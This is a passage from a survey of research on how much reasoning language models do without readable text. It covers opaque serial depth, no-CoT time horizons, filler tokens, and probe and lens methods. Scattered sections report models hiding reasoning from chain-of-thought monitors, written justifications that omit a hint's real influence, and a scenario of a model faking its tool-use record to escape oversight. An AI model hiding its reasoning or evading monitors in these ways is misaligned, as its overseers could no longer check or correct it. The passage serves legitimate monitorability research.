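Another advantage of a continuous thought is that one vector can hold several options at once. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, applied this to the problem of finding which of two nodes in a graph can be reached from a given start by following arrows between nodes. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for such problems writes a number of tokens that grows with the square of the input's length. Zhu and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that needs no more continuous thoughts than the graph's diameter, which is the number of arrows on the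 shortest route between the two nodes that are farthest apart.

In a simplified version of their construction, each node v has its own vector e(v), and these vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The first layer gathers the two ends of each arrow at one position. After t thoughts, the model holds

$$h_t=\frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_t|}}\sum_{v\in V_t}e(v)$$

where Vₜ is the set of nodes that one can reach in at most t moves, and |Vₜ| is their number. In the next pass, attention in the second layer takes the dot product of hₜ with the vector for the start of each arrow. This is positive if the arrow starts in Vₜ and zero if it doesn't, so attention can pick out the arrows that leave the set and add the vectors of the nodes they lead to. The MLP then gives all the nodes equal weight again.

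If the arrows are A→B, A→C, B→D and C→E, the model starts with A alone, holds A, B and C after one thought, and holds all five nodes after two. It answers with whichever of the two candidate nodes has a positive dot product with the final thought. This is a breadth-first search that keeps its whole frontier in a single vector. A written token can represent B or C but not both, so a model that writes out its steps has to follow one branch at a time or use more tokens.

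In these constructions, as in the one for Turing machines, the researchers choose the weights by hand. This proves that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them, and only experiments can show whether trained continuous-thought models search this way. No training method can overcome the upper limits, and a trained model may fall far short of them.

### Opaque serial depth

To apply such limits to real models, one needs a more precise unit than the layer. An attention layer involves more successive operations than a simple matrix multiplication, and a new design may not have layers in the usual sense. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose counting elementary operations instead. They rewrite the network as a circuit in which each gate performs one simple operation on one or two numbers.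 The depth of the function f that the network computes is then

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f)=\min_{C}\ \max_{P\text{ in }C}\ \mathrm{length}(P)$$

Here C ranges over circuits that compute f, and P over the paths through each circuit from input to output. The size of C must be polynomial in the number of the network's parameters, which rules out a giant table that lists every answer. The researchers mark the points in the computation that a person can read, such as the prompt and the written tokens. Opaque serial depth is the greatest computational depth between marked points. Finding the minimum over all circuits is generally intractable, so they calculate an upper bound from the circuit that the network's design implies.

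The paper illustrates the count with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Multiplying numbers by weights takes one step, since all the multiplications can happen at once. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs. Applying a ReLU takes one step.

- The first hidden layer takes 2 steps, a multiplication and a ReLU.
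- The second takes 4, a multiplication, two rounds of addition and a ReLU.
- The output takes 3, a multiplication and two rounds of addition.

The total is 9. Running the second hidden layer five times in a loop would raise it to 2 + 5 × 4 + 3 = 25 without adding weights.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models of 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. Longer texts barely change these bounds, and doubling the length adds only 8 steps for the smallest model. Other designs behave very differently. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the size of an activation, T the number of tokens and K the number of continuous thoughts.

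| Design | How the upper bound grows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from each token to the next | (L + T) log D |
| Continuous-thought model, if nobody can read the thoughts | K L (log T + log D) |
| Model with a lasting memory of unreadable activations | No bound in terms of L, T and D |

The result depends heavily on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this partly to judgement. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research, offer a rule that developers can apply before they train a model. A point counts as readable if

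- pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code;
- the model can still output only tokens that got their meaning from that pre-training, apart from a few markers with a clear purpose;
- nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as a different kind of data.

Continuous thoughts fail the second condition. The third condition rules out a loophole in which a developer converts activations into text and back at every step, using the words only as a code for the activations. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't break the rule, even if it makes the chain of thought illegible, so the depth that Sheffield and colleagues calculate can stay the same while the text becomes useless to a monitor. They accept this because they want a figure available in advance, and they recommend measuring monitorability separately.

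For a standard transformer with L layers, activations of size d and a text of S tokens, their estimate is

$$L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\big)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With d = 4,096 and S = 65,536, each layer counts for 48 + 16 + 17 = 81 steps. A sixteen-layer model then has a depth of 16 × 81 = 1,296. If its middle eight layers run five times, an activation passes through 48 layers and the depth is 3,888. If the sixteen-layer model instead feeds back 1,000 continuous thoughts, the depth is about 1.3 million, whereas writing 1,000 ordinary tokens leaves it at 1,296. By this measure, Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000.

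Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers regularly publish the rough distribution of opaque serial depth across their most capable models, including internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. An outside body would verify the figures without having to see the architecture. Interviews with employees could be enough, if employees could also blow the whistle to that body. Developers would also publish evidence on how well monitoring works, including tests in which someone prompts or trains a model to hide its reasoning, and let outside experts see the unredacted results. Each developer would also publish a policy stating which architectures it considers risky and what evidence would show that an architecture is acceptable.

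### What a depth bound guarantees

In its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends preferring architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, other things being equal. Korbak and colleagues argued that long planning would then have to go through the text. Redwood Research gives the example of a model trying to set up a rogue copy of itself, which could consider many strategies in parallel but would probably have to develop one of them and revise it several times. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits can't solve some planning problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

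Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, a co-author of the paper by Korbak and colleagues, doubts that the bounds on real models are tight enough to help. The forum essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes his summary of what experts on circuit complexity have told him, which is that a limit on depth achieves little unless it is very low. Irving calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound".

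The theorems keep the depth fixed while the input grows without limit, but real prompts have a maximum length. Within that length, a hundred layers could be enough for a task that no fixed number of layers can solve for inputs of every length. In the cup game, for example, a list of a million swaps takes only 20 rounds of combining, so a model with a hundred layers would have more than enough if it could do one round in every layer or two.

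The meaning of "hundreds" also depends on the unit, and the essay takes Irving to mean layers. It also cites the safety researcher Fabien Roger, who put the line between reasoning in text and neuralese at 100,000 serial operations without readable text. Roger counts about 400 serial operations in GPT-3's forward pass, so the model could loop 250 times before it reached the line. The formula of Sheffield and colleagues gives GPT-3 a depth of about 8,000, which would allow only twelve loops. A threshold therefore means little without a counting method. Sheffield and colleagues suggest reporting a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's.

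The essay raises the further problem that a model may need very little hidden reasoning to escape oversight. It might only have to find a way to fake the record of its tool use, after which it could do the rest of its thinking unmonitored, so it wouldn't have to form a complete plan in one forward pass. Researchers can directly test how much a model can work out without writing, and Sheffield and colleagues regard depth as a complement to such tests.

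A limit on the depth per token can also miss hidden paths that run from one token to the next. As a transformer processes text, it caches the vectors that attention will need at later positions. If a looped model stores these separately for each round, round 3 at one token reads what round 3 stored at earlier tokens, so information never moves back to an earlier round. But Geiping and colleagues, who built the looped model Huginn, also proposed a version in which rounds share cache space, so this restriction need not hold.

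Suppose a looped model runs eight rounds per token but has cache space for only four. Round 5 then overwrites what round 1 stored, and at the next token, round 1 reads the result of round 5. This returns information to the start of the loop without turning it into a word. The chain of computation can grow by four rounds with every token, or about 4,000 over a thousand tokens, although the model never runs more than eight rounds per token. Sheffield and colleagues confirm that opaque serial depth in this design grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The model still has to emit tokens to continue the chain, but those tokens could be filler. A developer that published only the number of rounds per token would omit this additional depth.

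## Behavioural tests of what models solve without written reasoning

No-CoT tests make a model answer without writing any reasoning first. If the model still gets a problem right, any reasoning behind the answer must have happened in its activations. Outsiders can run these tests on commercial models because they don't require access to the network's internals.

### Mathematics without any working

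In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) gave a range of models mathematics problems and told them to reply with only the number. The prompt contained ten solved examples in the same format. For Anthropic's models, he also began the reply with "Answer:" so that the number had to come next.

A model that answers correctly without written reasoning may have memorised the answer, and Greenblatt found the best-known competition problems unsuitable for this reason. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 80–90% of them right without written reasoning and did about as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones, whereas a model that worked out the answers should do worse on harder problems. He therefore collected 907 mostly easy problems, chiefly from American middle-school contests and obscure Hungarian ones. The success rate on these fell smoothly with difficulty,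 and Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them.

With a slightly more helpful prompt, the model solved about half of the problems that would take a strong high-school competitor three to four minutes. For example, it correctly counted the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (7 × 5 × 3 = 105). It failed on another problem in the same range, which asks how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11 (the answer is eight).

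Greenblatt thinks that most of these problems were probably somewhere in the training data, though usually not next to their answers. Random arithmetic gives better protection against memorisation. He generated 3,000 expressions such as

$$(77-(-56))-\big(-65-((-35\times 23)\,/\!/\,30)\times(-68)\big)$$

where // means division rounded down to a whole number. Five of the six operations here form a chain, in which each needs the result of the one before. Opus 4.5 gave the exact value of 46% of the expressions, and it can hardly have remembered them, so it must have calculated. The score doesn't reveal how. The model might work outwards from the innermost brackets, as a person would, or it might estimate the size of the result by one route and find the last digits by another.

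### Meaningless tokens that help

Greenblatt also tried placing filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, between the problem and the answer. On the competition problems, this raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%, a difference far too large to be chance. Rows of dots and the dummy text "lorem ipsum" worked about as well as numbers. Stating the problem several times had a similar effect and was more reliable, especially for weaker models. The table gives some of his results for random arithmetic.

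| Model | Problem stated once | With filler (counting to 100) | Problem stated ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 14.2% |

According to a comment on Redwood Research's blog, filler tokens can help because they come after the problem, so the layers at each filler position can attend to it and do some work on it. The position that produces the answer can then attend to the results. Filler placed before the problem would be useless, because tokens can't attend to later ones. Extra positions let the model do more computation in parallel but add no layers, so they barely change its opaque serial depth.

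Opus 4.5 gained almost as much from filler when the prompt didn't explain it, and just as much when the prompt described the numbers as distractors. It therefore seems unlikely that filler helps just by signalling that the question deserves a careful answer. Greenblatt is less sure which parts of a problem benefit. His datasets involve a lot of arithmetic, and the results are consistent with filler helping only with the arithmetic.

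Older models could not use filler text to improve their answers. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that filler can match a written chain of thought on certain tasks, but cited earlier findings that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from it on common benchmarks. In Greenblatt's tests, the first model to benefit measurably was Claude 3 Opus, released in early 2024, so the ability had existed for well over a year before he found it. A monitor reading the text would see only a model counting to 300. In principle, a model could use any routine text it writes for the same purpose.

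### From scores to human minutes

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, extends Greenblatt's work to 43 benchmarks. It expresses the results in terms of how long the tasks take humans, since a score of 45% means little unless the reader knows how hard the problems were. The benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and safety-related skills such as hiding messages in text. The 14 models range from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026).

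For each question, the researchers need the time a person would take with a calculator, pencil and paper. They had measurements for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate the time, after showing it examples of human times. They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results. One can write such a curve as

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

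where p is the model's chance of success on a question that takes a person time t, and k determines how steeply that chance falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

GPT-5.5 has a no-CoT time horizon of about three minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The researchers calculated the interval by repeating the fit on 10,000 random resamples of the benchmarks, questions and runs, so its width partly reflects how much the estimate depends on the choice of benchmarks.

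Some tasks take people a long time for reasons that hardly affect a language model. One benchmark asks the model to spot sabotage in the record of another AI agent's actions. A person has to read the record from beginning to end, while a transformer processes all its tokens in parallel. Other questions test factual recall, which Ward and colleagues acknowledge is not purely reasoning. A person might need minutes to remember a fact that a model retrieves in a few layers. A suite with many such tasks produces a long horizon even if the model can do only short chains of reasoning. Three minutes of human time therefore measures how much work the model can replace, not how many consecutive reasoning steps it can do.

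The researchers also measured a question's difficulty by the number of tokens OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini needs to solve it. They let o3-mini try each question eight times, took the shortest successful attempt and dropped any question it never solved. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 can solve questions that take o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. This measure avoids guesses about how quickly people solve the questions, but o3-mini may use many of those tokens for repetition or checking.

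Without written reasoning, the time horizon has doubled about every 373 days since 2019 (interval 167 to 691 days), and the token horizon about every 437 days. When models can write out their reasoning, the time horizon on software tasks has doubled about twice as fast, according to earlier work by the evaluation group METR. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning.

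They regard their figures as a lower bound on what models could do without visible reasoning, because answering immediately is unnatural for a model trained to reason first, and because a model might also hide reasoning in innocent-looking output. They don't claim that current models hide anything. In their view, three minutes might be enough to decide whether to obey an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not to plan a long-term bid for power.

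### GPT-6 Astra outgrows the test

Ward and colleagues projected a no-CoT time horizon of about seven minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra probably passed that in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports the model's scores on 37 of the same benchmarks, including scores of at least 98% on ten of them.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
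| Questions about cause and effect | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (finding the rule behind coloured grids) | 28% | 92% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles with arithmetic clues) | 3% | 15% |

The lookup test resembles the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, but with more steps. Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten steps. Filler still helped it with harder material such as competition mathematics, where counting to 500 raised its score by another 12 points. But counting to 10 lowered its score by 14 points on a set of questions about strategic scheming.

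Such high scores make the horizon hard to calculate. A fit to Astra's short-answer results gives a horizon of 2.5 hours, with practically no upper limit on the estimate, because the curve hardly drops over the available task lengths. Its slope parameter, k, is only 0.28, so a five-point rise in accuracy near the midpoint would double the horizon. The researchers added ten hypothetical benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This reduced the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour.

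A reader objected that the data don't support this assumption. The researchers replied that Astra does badly even on some short puzzles, so it would surely fail much longer ones. That is plausible, but the estimate still depends on how many imaginary benchmarks they add and how long those benchmarks' tasks are. Across the combinations they tried, the central estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours, and they judged 15 to 40 minutes the most likely range. An alternative is to calculate a separate horizon for each of the 16 benchmarks that allow it. These horizons range from 15 seconds to 2.6 hours, with a median of two to three minutes, but this method leaves out the tasks Astra has mastered.

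The UK AI Security Institute got a similar figure when it tested Astra on competition mathematics alone. It measured a no-CoT horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which could have inflated the estimate, so the agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it looks. But leaked competition problems couldn't explain the gains on grids and chained lookups, and OpenAI also found that Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models when prevented from reasoning in writing.

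### Better prediction brings more silent reasoning

Astra reportedly loops its layers, which could explain part of the jump, but comparing two finished products can't separate the effect of the architecture from the effects of other changes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the possible causes individually, including pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. It found that no-CoT reasoning improves with some architectural changes and with lower perplexity in the base model (the model after pretraining alone).

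Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. The basic aim of pretraining is to reduce perplexity, which developers have done for years by using larger models and more data.

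The forum author draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also finds a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and the finished model's no-CoT ability. A likely reason is that a lot of text gives results without the working. A textbook's answer key may print only "105", and a model can predict that number only if it remembers it or computes it within one forward pass. The correlation doesn't prove this explanation, since models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger. But if the relationship holds, ordinary progress in pretraining will keep increasing what models can do without written reasoning, even if they don't use loops or continuous thoughts. draganover wants all the leading developers to publish the relationship between perplexity and no-CoT horizons in their own models.

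### Simple tasks that models still fail

Models with long horizons can still fail at tasks that a child could do. They have had trouble retrieving several facts from memory and computing with them in a single pass. One user reported that GPT-5.5, without written reasoning, couldn't reliably count down while replacing every multiple of 7 with another word, even with numbers below 100.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave 205 models a string of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas, and asked how many there were. They lengthened the string until a model was wrong more often than right. Half of the measurements reached this point at 50 items or fewer, and the best model managed 627. Accuracy stayed close to perfect up to each model's limit and then collapsed.

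Turning on written reasoning left the median limit unchanged across 77 models that can run with or without it, although it typically used 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan suggest that, because the items are identical, a model that notes a running total partway through can't find the matching place in the string. Written reasoning extends a model's range considerably on tasks where the model can label the intermediate results.

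The errors hint at the hidden steps. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 wrong answers, as if it kept the hundreds separately from the rest and dropped one. It made the same mistake when it had to answer in words, so it probably makes it before writing the number. But this model reasons in text before it answers, and Dai and Fan can't rule out that it loses the hundred in that text.

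A model that answers wrongly may still hold the relevant information. Dai and Fan also examined the activations of six models with public weights. Beyond the point where the answers went wrong, the early layers still held a rough signal that rose with the true number of items, but the later layers no longer turned it into a correct answer. No behavioural test could have distinguished this from a model that no longer tracked the count.

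### Written reasoning that leaves out the cause

When a model writes out its reasoning, testers can check whether the text contains what the answer depended on. OpenAI asked three models who was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told them to think about anything else in their chain of thought. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol discussed the question anyway. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the correct answer. This shows that the written text can be irrelevant to the answer, but Astra may have simply recalled the answer, so the example doesn't show that it did much hidden reasoning.

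OpenAI tested harder problems by giving models a coding task and a secret maths problem, whose answer they had to hide in the code. The maths problems were ones that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that could read both its reasoning and its actions detected the work every time, as Korbak and colleagues would expect.

Models also leave things out of their written reasoning without being asked to. In one type of test, OpenAI adds something to a prompt, such as a hint, and compares the model's answers with and without it to see whether it had an influence. A monitor then reads the chain of thought and tries to tell whether it did. On a set of health questions involving a patient's opinion, the addition changed Astra's answers, but its written reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra did worse on this test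 than GPT-5.6 Sol, even when their chains of thought were equally long. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the addition more often than Sol's did, and on these questions they were more open about it than its chain of thought was.

Comparing the two sets of answers shows that the addition affected them, but not where it entered the computation or what it replaced. The comparison works only because the testers know what they added. In an ordinary conversation, there is no second set of answers, and a monitor reading a plausible justification doesn't know which omission to look for.

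## Reading activations with probes and vocabulary lenses

Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for a hidden step directly instead of inferring it from the model's answers. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts one chosen property from an activation.

### What a probe's accuracy means

To build a probe that detects French, a researcher runs the model on a few thousand texts, some of them French, and saves the activation h at one layer for each. The probe then computes

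$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training adjusts the direction w and the offset b until p is close to 1 for French texts and close to 0 for the others. The language model's weights don't change. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on texts left out of training.

High accuracy can be misleading. If 90% of the texts are in English, a probe that always answers "not French" is right at least 90% of the time. The probe may also learn the task itself. Activations usually reveal which word the model is reading, so a probe trained to identify nouns could memorise a list of them, even if the model represents nothing about parts of speech.

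John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The model can't have learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. If a probe got 97% on nouns and 95% on random labels, we would learn very little about the model from its success. Linear probes were more selective than probes with a hidden layer, which have more capacity to memorise.

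Control tasks don't test whether the model uses the information. An activation may contain a feature that no later layer uses, and a probe would find it just as easily. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the machine-learning platform Hugging Face, distinguishes decodable information from information that affects the output. A failed probe isn't conclusive either, because it may have tested for the wrong property, as happened with the Othello model.

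### How early the answer appears

Probes can help determine whether a model already has its answer when it starts writing its reasoning. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested this on 12 tasks, using the open model Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they trained to reason about these tasks. They applied a probe at every token of the written reasoning to predict the final answer. Their probes are more flexible than linear ones. Each compresses the activation, applies a non-linear function, expands the result and passes it through the model's unembedding.

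In one task, the model has to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The probe's accuracy stayed near 50%, which is chance, until the model had counted the last digit, and then rose above 90%. In another task, the model has to decide whether two points lie on the same loop of arrows. The probe could predict the answer only after the model had traced a complete path or loop in its written reasoning. Both models also did little better than chance on these tasks when they answered without written reasoning, so the probe results and the behavioural tests both indicate that the models relied on the written steps to reach their answers.

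On easier tasks, the early activations gave a rough indication of the answer, although the prediction stabilized only near the end. Xu and colleagues interpret this as pattern-matching rather than a finished plan. They also used such signals to predict when written reasoning was unnecessary, and could skip it on up to 16.2% of problems with almost no loss of accuracy. But a probe trained on thousands of questions might itself learn which answers tend to go with which questions, so an early prediction doesn't prove that the model has settled on an answer.

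### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A probe can find only the property it was trained on, whereas a lens needs no list of properties, because it ranks every token in the model's vocabulary. The first was the logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced in 2020. It works in three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and save the activation h at layer ℓ.
2. Skip all the remaining layers and apply the model's final normalisation and unembedding W.
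3. Sort the tokens by their scores.

In symbols, the readout is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

This is reasonable in late layers, where the residual stream already contains most of what the unembedding will receive. *J-Space* demonstrates the method on Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the top tokens are plausible but uninformative continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

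The logit lens mostly produces gibberish in early layers because later layers change how the model represents concepts. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, and the unembedding reads "spider" from the direction (0, 1). An early layer stores the concept along (1, 0), and later layers swap the two coordinates. The logit lens takes the dot product of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is zero, so it doesn't detect the concept even though the model will use it later.

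The tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for such changes by learning a matrix A and an offset b for each layer:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\big)$$

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report that, because of this objective, the lens tends to produce the final answer from early clues and skip the steps that lead to it. On a question whose answer, "red", depends on identifying Mars, it showed "red" from about a third of the way through the network, while "Mars" ranked lower. In the earliest layers, nearly all its advantage over the logit lens came from the offset b, which is the same for every input. They therefore prefer the logit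 lens for studying intermediate steps. It did show "Mars" in the later layers, and they find it very useful in practice because in those layers it reveals many of the same steps as their own newer lens.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It also applies a matrix to the activation before the unembedding, but derives the matrix from how activations at layer ℓ affect the final activations. A very small change to an activation at layer ℓ changes the final activations in proportion, and the Jacobian is the matrix of these proportions. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in coordinate i of the final activation per unit of a tiny change in coordinate j at layer ℓ.

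A change at position t can affect the final activation at that position and at every later position t′. The J-lens averages over all such pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, which resemble the text that models see in pretraining:

$$J_\ell=\underset{\text{prompts},\;t\le t'}{\mathrm{average}}\;\frac{\partial y_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Here y is the final activation at position t′, and the fraction stands for the Jacobian of one pair of positions.

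The result is one matrix per layer, which one can then apply to any activation:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

In the two-dimensional example, J swaps the coordinates, turning (1, 0) into (0, 1), so the lens detects the spider. If J were the identity matrix, the lens would be the same as the logit lens.

Averaging over unrelated prompts separates a concept from its use in a particular prompt. When a prompt asks how many legs a web-spinning animal has, a stronger representation of "spider" makes the model more likely to say "8". In most other texts, it makes the model more likely to mention spiders, so averaging keeps the link to the word "spider" and removes the link to "8".

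The J-lens also benefits from including later positions. In the paper's tests, versions that considered only the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses from outside experts whom Anthropic invited to comment on the work. They include a review by Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind. Nanda gives the example of a model reading "Michael Jordan". It retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan" because the information may be useful later, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word.

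Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. The J-lens was the best at finding these steps on all six sets, and it beat the other lenses even when the researchers averaged over only ten prompts. It was the worst at predicting the model's next token. They regard this as an advantage because the aim is to see what comes before the answer.

In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The model copied the sentence as instructed. At a token in the middle of "crookedly", the J-lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in successively higher layers. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in that order. Neither model's output included any of this working.

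### A small part of each activation

Each row of the matrix WJ is a direction that stands for one token. The vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so one could combine these directions to reproduce any activation in infinitely many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time and no negative amounts. They define the J-space as the set of all vectors of the form

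$$a_1v_1+a_2v_2+\dots+a_kv_k,\qquad a_i\ge 0$$

where the v's are any k token directions, with k usually no more than 25. Despite its name, the J-space isn't a subspace, because the sum of two such vectors may need up to 2k directions. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in this set, and whatever is left over lies outside it.

They chose 25 because, for a typical middle-layer activation, adding more token directions improved the match no more than adding random ones. These 25 directions never accounted for more than 10% of the activation's variance beyond what random directions explained. Most of an activation's content is therefore outside the J-space, including much of the information used to track syntax and formatting.

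The J-lens gives meaningful readouts only in some layers. Gurnee and colleagues numbered the layers of every model from 0 to 100 and found mostly noise before about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, the readouts contain concepts that persist over several tokens. After that, they switch to the next word of the output.

Another experiment compared the J-lens with linear probes. The researchers showed the model some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose sharply in the J-lens ranking, but a probe for Python code, with its J-space component removed, barely responded. The same probe did respond to real Python code. With verb tense, the researchers found the reverse: a sentence in the past tense strongly activated the tense probe, but "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. The model can therefore represent a property in one form when processing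 text and in another when considering the property by name.

### Swapping one concept for another

To find out whether the model uses what the J-lens shows, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another in the middle of a run. Suppose they want to replace "spider" with "ant". They first find the amounts c₁ and c₂ of the two token directions v₁ and v₂ whose combination comes closest to the activation h. They then exchange these amounts:

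$$h\;\to\;h+(c_2-c_1)\,v_1+(c_1-c_2)\,v_2$$

If the activation h contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", the swap subtracts 2.8 units of the "spider" direction and adds 2.8 units of the "ant" direction. The part of the activation perpendicular to both directions stays the same. The swap changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6 on the question of how many legs the animal that spins webs has.

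Across 50 questions of this kind, a swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, such as "8". This suggests that the model looks up the animal first and the number of legs afterwards. If the direction for "spider" instead contained a little of "8", so that swapping it changed the answer directly, both swaps should work at the same depth.

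The researchers also tested whether the J-space component of a concept matters more than the rest. They found a direction for each concept by averaging activations from suitable prompts, without using the J-lens. They then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. In one test, the model chose an item such as a sport and then named it, and a swap succeeded if the replacement was among the model's five most likely answers. In the other, the model answered two-step questions, and a swap succeeded only if the expected new answer ranked first.

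| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token directions from the J-lens | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Part outside the J-space | 5% | 28% |
| Part outside, with the J-space held constant | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space contained only about 6–7% of the concept's variance in the first test and 10–15% in the second, yet it produced most of the effect. The last row shows that the part outside the J-space had an effect mainly because later layers copied the concept back into the J-space.

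Several kinds of question can draw on the same representation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that a single swap of "France" for "China" changed a model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. But in a larger test with 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer at normal strength, and 101 did at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps between countries worked, but none between number words did. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them inside it in directions that don't match the words.

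### What survives without the J-space

Some tasks don't depend on the J-space even when the relevant concept appears in it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages that didn't name the language they were written in. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. This changed the model's answer to French when it was asked for the language, and from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages.

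In another test, the model continued text whose lines were all roughly the same length. To break the lines correctly, it had to track how many characters it had written. No numbers appeared in the J-lens as it wrote, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. A lens can therefore miss information that the model is using, whereas a probe can detect unused information.

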